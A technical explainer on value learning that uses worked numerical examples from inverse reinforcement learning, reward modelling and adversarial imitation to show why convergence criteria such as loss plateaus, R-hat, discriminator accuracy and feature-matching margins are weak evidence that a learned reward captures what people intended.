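# Convergence criteria as evidence that a value-learning procedure succeeded

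## What is a value learner looking for, and what would count as success?

Value learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from evidence such as demonstrations of a task or choices between pairs of outcomes. They usually produce a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state, action or response. A second procedure then trains a system to score well by that rule. Both procedures run until a measurement, called a convergence signal, meets a condition the engineers have set. For example, the loss might drop below a threshold, the behaviour might match the demonstrations within a tolerance, or a curve might flatten.

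A value learner can meet a convergence criterion without having found what people wanted. How strongly meeting the criterion supports a claim of success depends on what counts as finding what people wanted, and on how often a learner that has found something else also meets it.

### States, rewards and regret

Most of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, an agent takes an action, and a new state follows with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. For a car, the state includes the position and speed of the car and the traffic around it, and the actions are steering, braking and accelerating. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions.

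The reward function scores each step. The return is the total over a whole run, with later rewards usually counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three steps with a reward of 1 each give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return.

Regret is how much less true reward a policy gets on average than the best available policy. If the best driving policy averages a return of 10 and the car's policy averages 9, the regret is 1. A policy can have no regret under the learned reward function but high regret under the one people intended, and only regret under the intended reward function is relevant to whether people should ride in the car.

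Why not write the reward by hand? Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try it for a car merging onto a congested freeway. The car earns +1 for an action that brings its speed closer to that of the traffic near the junction, and −1 for an action that widens the difference. That captures one aspect of a good merge. It ignores the gap to the car in front and the gap to the car behind, and every term one adds needs a weight against all the others. (An explainer from 2018, The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, gives the awkward case: someone would have to settle exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.)

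### Learning from demonstrations

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is to extract the reward function that a given optimal behaviour optimises. Arora and Doshi reduce most later methods to one loop. The learner guesses a reward function, computes the best policy for it, and compares that policy's behaviour with the demonstrations. It then adjusts the guess to shrink the difference, and repeats the process until the difference is small enough.

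The guess needs some form, and a common one is a weighted sum of features:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

One feature might measure speed and another the distance to the car ahead. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that it accumulates on average. The policy's expected return is the sum of these feature expectations, each multiplied by its weight.

Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, including one that gives zero reward for everything. Ng and Russell already saw this difficulty, which affects the whole subject.

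### Learning from comparisons

People can recognise some behaviours that they cannot demonstrate, such as a good backflip by a simulated robot with an inhuman body. To teach such behaviours, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned a reward from the answers. At the same time, a policy trained on the network's current output, and the next clips came from the policy's latest behaviour. The backflip took about an hour of human time. A network that learns from human comparisons to score responses or trajectories is called a reward model.

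Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

For video clips, r(A) is the sum of the rewards over the steps in the clip. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of preferring A, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. They also modified the formula to include a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people still make mistakes when one clip is far better than the other.

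Training then adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the log loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose a person picked A over B. The loss on that comparison is 0.13 if the reward model scores A higher by 2, 0.69 if it scores them the same, and 2.13 if it scores A lower by 2, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons kept out of training on which the reward model agrees with the human label. It is a blunter measure because a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 10.

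To keep data out of training, practitioners commonly divide it into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, use the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop, and save the test set until the end so that it can't influence any earlier choice. Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction 1/e of the comparisons (about 37%) as validation data for each network, and tuned a penalty on large weights so that validation loss stayed 10% to 50% above training loss. In IRL the equivalent is to withhold a few of the demonstrations. A large gap between training and validation loss reveals memorisation but little else, because all three sets normally come from the same people looking at the same sort of material.

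Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) carries this machinery over to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, has the recipe in three stages:

1. People write demonstrations of good answers, and the developers fine-tune a pretrained language model to imitate them.
2. Labellers compare several outputs for the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer.
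3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The vocabulary shifts a little on the way. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the prompt takes the place of the state and the whole response is a single action. No next state follows, so discounting drops out. The last stage also usually carries a penalty for drifting away from the model it started from:

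maximise: average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The penalty exists because the reward model is only a proxy for the true reward. Training a policy against a proxy for long enough makes the true reward stop rising and start to fall, which is called overoptimisation. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that Lambert calls post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

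In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) divide the work in any domain into learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. They also ask how anyone would know that the result is aligned with the user's intentions. Answering that question requires first establishing what to check for.

### Four things that "success" can mean

A program might learn to drive from recordings of a careful instructor, all made on dry days in one town, and from a few thousand comparisons by people who watched pairs of clips filmed through the windscreen.

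The weakest criterion for success is that *the learned reward fits the data*. The instructor slowed down before every crossing, and the learned reward gives high scores to doing the same. It also agrees with nearly all the held-out comparisons. At this stage, the reward has not yet been used to drive a car. Log loss and held-out accuracy both measure this fit well.

One can also require that *the reward yields good behaviour in the training environment*. A policy trained on the reward, driving in the same town on a dry day, should then drive about as well as the instructor did. For many purposes that is the whole goal. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng promise only this. Their algorithm outputs a policy that performs close to the expert under the expert's own unknown reward function, and they say it may never recover that function.

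*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that judging a reward by the policy it produces can mislead in both directions. A sound reward looks bad if the training algorithm fails to optimise it, and a wrong reward can look fine. In the paper's example, the user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent still goes to A, as it should. If A is the car's usual road, B a detour and C a short cut along the pavement, the mistake doesn't show in the car's daily driving until roadworks close the usual road, and then the car takes the pavement instead of the detour.

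This happens with trained networks too. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward network trained for a small grid world. The network's outputs differed substantially from the true reward outside its training setting, but policies trained on the two rewards earned almost identical returns, both in that setting and in a second one. The paper describes this as getting lucky, because the learned reward would have sent the agent towards an object that destroys the goal if one had been added.

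A stricter criterion is therefore that *the reward yields good behaviour in new environments or for new policies*. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers wrote its reward with clear weather in mind. Such a car might later meet snow, or a town with trams. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that is built to tell grass from dirt and prefer dirt, and then meets lava. Its terrain classifier produces nonsense, so the reward for crossing lava is an arbitrary number, and the robot may well drive in. This kind of failure can be measured when the true reward is known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) generates 100 random variations of each test environment, finds the best policy for the learned reward in each, and averages the share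 of true value that those policies lose.

People often forget that a learned reward should also work for new policies. Suppose the manufacturer replaces its driving software and trains the new version from scratch on the stored reward. That reward was learned alongside the old policy, so it only had to be right about what that policy did. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a simulated running robot in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. Training the original policy for longer raised its own true return but lowered that of new policies trained on the finished reward. They argue that a method whose reward works only for its original policy has learned a policy and should not count as having learned a reward. That seems right, though it may not matter to a manufacturer who never means to change the software or leave the town.

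The strongest criterion is that *the reward captures the intended objective*, meaning what the people supplying the data want. The people who compared clips saw only footage from the windscreen camera, so the data contain nothing to distinguish drives that are safe from drives that only look safe in that footage. The learner may have learned to reward looking safe. A car with that reward could do well in snow, in other towns and with new software, on every check that relies on the same camera, and still pass cyclists far too closely just outside the frame.

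Theoretical papers write this as two functions. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, one function represents the designer's preferences between outcomes, and the agent optimises a proxy that only approximates it. Outside a simulation, nobody can inspect the first function to compare it with the proxy. Arora and Doshi consider several ways to measure the difference. Comparing the learned and true rewards number by number is misleading, because rescaling a reward changes its numbers but not the best policy. Comparing the resulting policies state by state is also misleading, because a single wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. They settle on the difference in value between the two policies under the true reward, but acknowledge that computing it requires the true reward. That reward is available in a benchmark, where somebody wrote it down, but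 not to people who are learning a reward because they could not write one down. In that situation, Christiano and colleagues describe the goal in ordinary language and have a person judge the behaviour.

I have ordered these by how much they require of the reward, but meeting a more demanding one does not guarantee meeting the less demanding ones. Even if the reward captures the intended objective perfectly, the car can still drive into hedges if the policy training failed.

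### How much a signal is worth

So the intended objective is out of direct reach, and a convergence signal is at best evidence about it. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the number of times more probable the signal is if learning succeeded than if it failed:

likelihood ratio = P(signal, given success) / P(signal, given failure)

Under Bayes' rule, the odds of success after seeing the signal equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

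The numbers that follow are illustrative and come from no experiment. Suppose that half of all training runs succeed, in the sense of capturing the intended objective. The convergence signal appears in 95% of the successes and in 80% of the failures. Out of 200 runs:

| | Signal appears | Signal missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 successes | 95 | 5 |
| 100 failures | 80 | 20 |
| Share that are successes | 95 of 175, about 54% | 5 of 25, or 20% |

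The likelihood ratio of the signal is 0.95 / 0.80, a little under 1.19, so seeing it raises confidence only slightly, from 50% to about 54%. Its absence has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.20, or one quarter, and lowers confidence much more, from 50% to 20%.

The signal's presence must shift confidence less than its absence does, because it appears in 175 of 200 runs. Seeing it therefore rules out very little, while its absence is rare and four times as common among failures as among successes. Confidence rises from 50% to 54% in the 87.5% of runs where the signal appears and falls to 20% in the other 12.5%, so the average remains 50%. Similarly, most unroadworthy used cars still start, so a buyer learns little from starting the engine, but a car that won't start is probably unroadworthy.

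The more important figure is therefore the 80% of failed runs that also converge. If the engineers improve their procedure until 100% of successful runs converge, instead of 95%, the signal raises confidence to about 56%. If they instead find a signal that appears in 95% of successes but only 10% of failures, it raises confidence to about 90%. Unfortunately, the rate among failures is also the harder one to measure, because it requires a set of runs known to have failed.

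A signal's likelihood ratio also depends on which kind of success is in question. Low loss on held-out comparisons is excellent evidence that a reward fits the data, since the two are nearly the same thing, but it can be no evidence that the reward matches the intended objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this into their method by treating two reward functions as equally likely if they would produce similar behaviour in the training environment, whichever one the designer wrote down. The car that ranks the pavement above the detour is an example. While the usual road is open, it drives identically to a car with the right ranking, so each day of faultless driving has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between the two rewards, and so do a thousand such days combined. The cars would behave differently if roadworks closed the road, so one morning of roadworks would be enough to distinguish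 the rewards.

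## How do reward learners decide they are done, and why do their signals level off?

Every value learner repeats a loop until something stops it. The methods compute different quantities on each pass, so they differ in what they can check. In many published runs, though, training stops because it reaches a fixed number of steps or runs out of data, not because a check is met. Someone then looks at the curve and sees that it is flat.

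### Matching the demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm stops when the instructor's margin over the policies found so far is small enough. Suppose driving is described by two features, keeping up with traffic and keeping a safe gap, and the instructor's feature expectations are (4, 3). The first policy leaves the car parked, which earns (0, 0). The algorithm looks for the weight vector, of length at most 1, that gives the instructor the widest margin over every policy found so far. Those weights are (0.8, 0.6), and the margin t is 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.

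Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for that reward. Say it keeps up with traffic by tailgating, for (8, 0). A car that tossed a coin before each drive, and either stayed parked or tailgated, would average (4, 0), which is closer to the instructor than either policy alone. The margin falls to 3, the distance from (4, 3) to (4, 0), and the new weights (0, 1) reward only the safe gap. The loop ends once t is at most a tolerance ε. Abbeel and Ng prove that this happens within a number of rounds proportional to

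k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

where k is the number of features. Halving the tolerance therefore a little more than quadruples the bound. A small t means that some mixture of the policies behaves like the instructor, as far as these features can measure.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also match features, but they choose among the many ways of doing so. They assume that a demonstrator picks a whole route with a probability that rises exponentially with its return, and they adjust the weights to make the observed routes as probable as possible. The slope of that objective is simple when actions have predictable outcomes:

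slope for weight k = (demonstrator's count of feature k) − (learner's expected count of feature k)

If a demonstrator changes lanes 3 times per trip and the learner's model predicts 5, the slope is −2, so the learner lowers the weight on lane changes. Ziebart and colleagues fitted such weights to more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from Pittsburgh taxis. The problem is convex, so once every slope reaches zero, no other weights on the same features fit the routes better.

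Software has to replace "zero" with a small threshold. The open-source library imitation stops its version of the method when the gradient norm (the overall size of the slopes) is at most 0.0001, or when the learner's expected number of visits to every state is within 0.001 of the demonstrator's. If neither happens, training ends after 1,000 iterations by default.

When demonstrations arrive in batches, the natural check is whether new ones still change anything. In *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018) describe a robot that watches two guards patrol a hallway and then has to reach a target cell without being seen. After each session, the robot updates its estimate of the guards' reward and computes the log likelihood, a measure of how well that reward explains the patrols so far. Learning stops when the log likelihood changes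 by no more than ε from one session to the next.

Arora and colleagues also give a rule that they consider more effective. Learning stops when the value lost by using the learned policy instead of the guards' own is no longer shrinking by more than ε. This requires knowing the guards' true policy, so they recommend the rule only for early testing of a method. In their experiments, incremental learning stopped when there were no more trajectories to process. The robot got through unseen in about 65% of runs when it had a full view. A version that refitted all the data at once never exceeded 40%, in part because it often hit a time limit before it converged.

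### Sampling a distribution of rewards

Bayesian IRL does not settle on a single reward. It starts with a prior over reward functions and works out a posterior, which gives the probability of each one in light of the demonstrations. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a common model of the expert:

P(action a in state s) is proportional to exp(α × Q(s, a))

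Here Q is the expected return from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. The posterior generally has no exact formula, so the learner draws samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through possible rewards that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In the simplest versions, small jumps produce samples that are nearly copies of each other, while large jumps mostly land on improbable rewards, which the algorithm rejects.

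So has the walk gone on for long enough? Statisticians usually run several walks, called chains, from scattered starting points and compare them. The standard measure is R-hat:

R-hat = √( ((N − 1)/N × W + V) / W )

W is the average variance within a chain, V is the variance of the chains' means, and N is the number of draws per chain. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) split each chain in half before computing R-hat, so that drift within a chain shows up as a difference between its halves.

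Suppose two chains sample the weight on keeping a safe gap. Each has a variance of 1, but one stays around −1 and the other around +1. Each chain looks settled on its own. Splitting both in half gives four means, −1, −1, 1 and 1. The variance of these means, V, is 1.33, so R-hat is about 1.53. If the means had agreed, R-hat would be about 1.

Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01, and an effective sample size above 400, meaning that the correlated draws carry as much information as more than 400 independent ones. Their R-hat limit is much stricter than the old threshold of 1.1, which they found R-hat could fall below well before convergence. In one test, they gave one of four chains only a third of the variance of the others. Over 1,000 repetitions, the traditional R-hat stayed well under 1.1, while their improved version detected the mismatch. *To MCMC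 or not to MCMC* (2025) describes 1.01 as a common threshold now.

Some researchers outside IRL apply these standards strictly. *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) accepts a run only if four chains meet both the R-hat and the sample-size thresholds for every parameter. By contrast, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 100 warm-up steps followed by 200 samples. Even if all 200 were independent, that would be half of what Vehtari and colleagues recommend. The run is probably this short to limit computation, since the sampler starts from scratch each time new demonstrations arrive. In the original form of Bayesian IRL, every reward the sampler tries also requires solving a planning problem. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists the difficulty of assessing convergence among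 the method's limitations.

Good mixing only means that the samples represent the posterior. If the demonstrations fit several very different rewards, the posterior includes them all, and R-hat can still be 1.00. A more relevant stopping rule would use the samples to bound regret, as *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does.

### Fooling a discriminator

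Adversarial methods use a second network in place of hand-picked features. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016, trains a discriminator to tell the demonstrator's actions from the learner's, and trains the policy to make that as hard as possible. According to *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), a suitable policy has emerged once the discriminator can no longer tell the difference. With equal numbers of both kinds of example, the discriminator should then output 0.5 for everything. It will be right half the time, with a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. (Confusingly, a reward model trained on comparisons has the same loss when it has learned nothing at all.)

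A discriminator in that state is useless as a reward, because it gives every action the same score. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by building the policy's own action probabilities, π(a|s), into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

If the discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere, exp(f) must equal π(a|s), so f equals log π(a|s). The reward f therefore still ranks the actions, even though the discriminator can no longer tell the policy's behavior from the expert's.

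The theory describes an equilibrium, but Fu and colleagues do not test for one, and their published algorithm loops N times. Similarly, for both methods, the imitation library ends training when another round would exceed the budget of environment steps, regardless of the discriminator's state.

### Stopping on held-out data

Neural networks can also train for too long. Past some point, a closer fit to the training data makes predictions about new data worse. Early stopping means halting before that happens, usually when the error on the validation set starts to rise. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows why it is hard to choose when to stop. One real validation curve had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The best minimum came at epoch 205, but it was only 1.1% better than one at epoch 45.

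Prechelt compares three families of rules:

- GL, for generalisation loss, stops when the validation error is a set percentage above its lowest value so far. If the lowest was 0.60 and the current value is 0.63, GL is 5.
- PQ divides GL by the recent progress in training, which is how far the average training error over the last five epochs exceeds the lowest in that stretch, in parts per thousand. With an average of 0.505 and a low of 0.500, progress is 10 and PQ is 0.5. If the average is only 0.501, progress is 2 and PQ is 2.5, so the same rise in validation error counts for more once training has slowed.
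- UP stops when the validation error has risen over several five-epoch strips in a row, however small the rises.

A simpler rule, called patience, ends the run after a set number of checks without a new best loss. The early-stopping package that JuliaHub documents uses six checks by default. Whichever rule ends the run, the engineer keeps the weights from the point where the validation error was lowest.

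Across 1,296 training runs on 12 problems, the slower stopping rules reduced test error by about 4% compared with the faster ones, but took about four times as long. The fastest rules matched the best validation error of their run about 60% of the time, and the slowest about 80%. Prechelt's networks had at most 32 hidden units, so these figures may not carry over to a modern reward model. The GL rules worked very poorly on a problem for which Prechelt had split a dataset by date instead of at random. A similar mismatch arises when a reward model's validation comparisons are older than the responses it will score.

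Reward model training in RLHF usually stops by a cruder rule, after one pass through the comparisons. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model for a single epoch because further passes soon made validation loss worse. Lambert's textbook describes one epoch as the most common practice, for the same reason. Validation loss is then used mainly to confirm that nothing went wrong.

### Why a curve goes flat

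A flat curve can mean that the learner has found the best fit available. The imitation library's tutorial *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows one such case and two less clear ones. Its task is Cliff World, a small windy grid where the expert earns an average return of 325 over 40 steps. The tutorial trains a linear reward and a small neural network on the expert's exact visit counts, then trains another network on ten sampled demonstrations.

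| Reward and data | Gradient norm, iteration 250 | Gradient norm, iteration 750 | Largest gap in visits to any state, iteration 750 | Average return of final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, exact counts | 3.27 | 1.42 | 12.9 | 116 |
| Neural network, exact counts | 0.256 | 0.19 | 0.047 | 325 |
| Neural network, ten demonstrations | 2.21 | 10.7 | 0.51 | 326 |

The linear reward lacks *capacity* because it can only rise or fall steadily across the grid, and the true reward has a more complicated shape. The linear reward's gradient norm started at 19.9 and kept falling, even though the policy earned about a third of the expert's return. With more time, the norm could presumably fall below the library's threshold, because the gradient reflects only errors that a linear reward could correct. The library would then stop as though training had succeeded, while the learner still spent far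 too long in some states.

In the run on ten demonstrations, the gradient norm rose almost fivefold while the policy performed as well as the expert. The likely reason is luck. Wind pushes the agent upwards with probability 0.3 at every step, and ten demonstrations contain particular gusts that no policy can reproduce. Training therefore keeps inflating the network's weights to close a gap that won't close. Anyone who ranked the three runs by final gradient norm would put this one last, behind the only run whose policy failed. These are single runs in a toy world, but they are enough to show that the signal and the result can move in opposite directions. (The learned reward was also "quite different" from the true one, which none of the numbers in the table reveal.)

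Another cause is a *decayed learning rate*. Engineers usually shrink the updates over the course of training. If the updates in each epoch are half as large as in the one before, the network can never move more than twice as far as it moved in the first epoch, so the curve flattens even if the optimum is farther away. Schedules also tend to reach their lowest rate just as the training budget runs out, so the curve looks settled when training was due to end anyway. For InstructGPT's reward model, the rate fell to a tenth of its starting value by the end of the single epoch. Raising the rate again for a while is a test that takes little compute. If the loss then settles at a lower level, the plateau came from the schedule.

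*Redundant data* also flatten a curve. If the patrol robot watches the guards walk the same stretch of hallway for another session, the log likelihood per step barely changes because the robot sees nothing new. That satisfies the first stopping rule even if the robot has never seen where the guards turn round. The curve might move again if the robot saw the other end of the hallway.

A *stuck sampler* gives the same appearance of convergence in Bayesian IRL. If both chains in the earlier example had settled around −1, R-hat would have been about 1, and nobody would have known about the equally good rewards around +1. Scattered starting points make this less likely but can't rule it out, because all the chains may miss some region of the posterior.

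Adversarial training can reach a *standoff*, and it can do so with the discriminator either too strong or too weak. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) explains the first case. If the learner's behaviour does not overlap with the demonstrator's at all, a discriminator can become perfect and give everything the learner does the same score, c. Policy training follows the average of the reward times the gradient of log π(a|s). With a constant reward, that average is

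c × Σ π(a|s) × ∇log π(a|s) = c × ∇Σ π(a|s) = c × ∇1 = 0

because the action probabilities always sum to 1. The policy stops improving while it is still easy to tell from the demonstrator. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study of more than 500,000 trained agents, likewise note that an overly accurate discriminator can make training difficult.

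A reward curve can also move while behaviour stays the same. The NEAR paper trained a simulated humanoid to walk, froze the policy, and kept training the discriminator. The rewards for the unchanged policy then varied widely.

A weak discriminator is more misleading, because its loss and accuracy resemble those of a successful run. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) used GAIL to train an agent for Klask, a table-top game in which players steer magnetic pegs. Training was stable, with a discriminator loss of about 0.68 and an accuracy of 55–60%, close to the ideal values of 0.693 and 50%. But the agent played badly. It drifted towards the centre, scored about 0.12 goals per episode, and put its peg in the goal in about 20% of episodes.

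Sohm and colleagues found that the discriminator had correctly learned to associate staying near the ball with expert play. But moving the peg across the full range of distances changed its output only from 0.50 to 0.52, which gave the policy little signal to improve on. They caution that they can't identify this as the cause. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while the agent sent commands of exactly 1.0 on 99.65% of steps, so the discriminator might have been separating the two by speed alone.

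That difference in speed also makes the accuracy figure suspicious, because a working discriminator should easily have spotted an agent that nearly always commanded five times the expert's top speed. The experimenters froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the agent's moves exceeded 75%. This is a reasonable way to keep training stable, but it also helps keep the measured accuracy near one half, whatever the agent does. Training a new discriminator on the finished policy, without that limit, would be a fairer check.

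With human demonstrations, the ideal discriminator reading of 0.5 may be unattainable. Orsini and colleagues used recordings of people opening doors and hammering nails with a simulated hand. The people could end an attempt when they thought the task was done, but the learner had to act for exactly 200 steps every time. The researchers observe that this difference may make it impossible to match the human distribution of states. If so, a good discriminator should always detect some difference, and a reading of exactly 0.5 would be a reason to suspect the discriminator.

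### The noise floor

Noisy labels also flatten a curve, and here one can calculate where. Suppose every label agrees with the person's true preference 73% of the time, and a reward model always knows which option the person truly prefers. If it gives that option a probability q, its average log loss is

loss = −0.73 × ln(q) − 0.27 × ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when q is 0.73, where it is 0.583, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Perfect knowledge of people's preferences therefore reduces the loss by only 0.11. A model that ranks every pair correctly but always assigns 90% probability to its choice is overconfident, and its loss of 0.699 is worse than guessing.

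If the training loss levels off near 0.60, the model may fit slightly noisier labels perfectly, since labels that are right 71% of the time have a loss floor of 0.602. The model could also be missing a feature. Suppose people compare pairs of drives from the passenger seat, while the reward model receives only measurements of how smooth each drive was. The plateau could occur because everyone prefers the smoother drive but chooses the wrong one by mistake in 29% of pairs. It could also occur with no labeling mistakes, if the smoother drive passed a cyclist too closely in 29% of pairs and people rightly chose the other one.

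| | Careless labels | Missing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the person's true preference | 71% | 100% |
| Pairs in which the label favours the smoother drive | 71% | 71% |
| Best log loss using smoothness alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Held-out accuracy of that model | 71% | 71% |
| Best log loss if the model also knows about the cyclist | 0.60 | 0 |
| Pairs on which two labellers agree | 59% | 100% |

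The best model, its loss curve and its held-out accuracy are the same in both cases, even though the model has learned exactly what people want in the first case and would reward a car for brushing past cyclists in the second. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because smooth drives would still win 71% of them.

The last two rows show how to tell the cases apart. Engineers can add the feature, if they think of it, or have a second person label the same pairs. Two people who each make independent errors on 29% of the pairs will agree on 0.71² + 0.29², or 59%, of them. But agreement measures only how consistent labellers are, and people who share a blind spot can agree on the wrong drive.

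Even when the noise level is known, the loss can level off near the floor while the model still misranks some pairs. Suppose repeated labelling establishes that labels are right 73% of the time, so the floor is 0.583 and a plateau at 0.60 is 0.017 too high. A model would produce that excess if it ranked about 4% of pairs the wrong way round and was right about the rest, and the 4% could include every pair in which a cyclist appeared. With 1,000 held-out comparisons, the average loss has a standard error of about 0.014, so the excess would be hard to distinguish from chance.

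## What does matching a demonstrator's behaviour guarantee?

Unlike most of the signals described so far, the stopping test in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm comes with a proof that the resulting behaviour is good. The proof holds even if nobody learns the demonstrator's reward, which makes this test the strongest candidate for a convergence criterion that counts as evidence of success.

Each round of the loop finds the weights that give the demonstrator the widest margin t over the policies found so far, then adds the best policy for those weights to the set. The margin t is also the distance from the demonstrator's feature expectations, μE, to those of the nearest mixture of policies in the set. The loop therefore stops once t ≤ ε, when some mixture's feature expectations are within ε of μE.

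### Why a small margin is enough

Suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, with weights w* of length at most 1. (Abbeel and Ng assume slightly more, that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.) A policy's expected return is then w*·μ, the sum of its feature expectations times their weights. For a mixture with feature expectations μ,

|demonstrator's return − learner's return| = |w*·(μE − μ)| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μE − μ‖ ≤ 1 × ε

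The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: multiplying two vectors in this way never gives more than the product of their lengths.

In the driving example, the two features are keeping up with traffic and keeping a safe gap, and a discount factor of 0.9 limits each feature's total to 10. The instructor's feature expectations are (6, 3) and the learner's are (5.9, 3.1), so the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. If the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), both drivers earn a total reward of 4.5. If the weights are (0.71, −0.71), with a reward for keeping up with traffic and a penalty for keeping a safe gap, their rewards differ by about 0.14. This is the largest difference possible for any weights of length 1 or less, so the bound holds even if the true weights are unknown.

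Given the assumptions, a mixture that falls short of the demonstrator by more than ε never passes the test. Passing therefore has an infinite likelihood ratio as evidence that the mixture performs within ε of the demonstrator, which is about as strong as a convergence signal can be.

### What the loop returns

The proof applies to a mixture of policies, but the loop returns a set of policies, and the guarantee for individual policies is weaker. For any reward weights, at least one policy in the set performs as well as the demonstrator to within ε, but which one depends on the weights.

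Suppose the set contains a policy that tailgates, with feature expectations (9, 0), and one that hangs back, with (3, 6). An even mixture of the two matches the instructor's (6, 3), so t is zero and the loop stops. If the true weights are (1, 0), the tailgating policy scores 9 and the instructor scores 6. If they are (0, 1), the cautious policy scores 6, the instructor 3 and the tailgating policy 0. An engineer who deploys the tailgating policy could therefore get a car that drives much worse than the instructor, even though the run converged.

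Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to get a single driver from these policies. A person can examine the policies and choose an acceptable one, and with k features never has to look at more than k + 1 of them. Alternatively, solving a small optimisation problem gives the proportions of the best mixture, and the car draws one policy at random in those proportions before each drive. In the example, it would tailgate on about half its drives and hang back on the others. Its average return equals the instructor's under every weighting, which is all the theorem guarantees, but no single drive resembles the instructor's.

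There is also sampling error, because the learner only has an estimate of μE. The proof allows half of ε for the distance between the mixture and the estimate, and half for the distance between the estimate and the truth. The latter stays within its half with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of demonstrations needed. The margin t does not measure the error from having too few demonstrations, because the learner can drive t to zero even when its only demonstration is unrepresentative.

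The bound on the number of rounds, given earlier, is very conservative. For two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, it is nearly 200,000 rounds, whereas Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiments for 30.

### The original experiments

Abbeel and Ng's other experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions with one feature each. About one region in ten carried a reward, and 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. They compared their algorithm with three simpler imitation methods, one of which copied the demonstrator's action in any state that appeared in the demonstrations and acted at random elsewhere. Their algorithm approached the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the others needed. It needed fewer still when they specified which regions carried rewards.

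The measure of performance was generous, though, because it used the value of the best policy in the returned set. Identifying that policy requires the true reward, which the experimenters had but a user would not.

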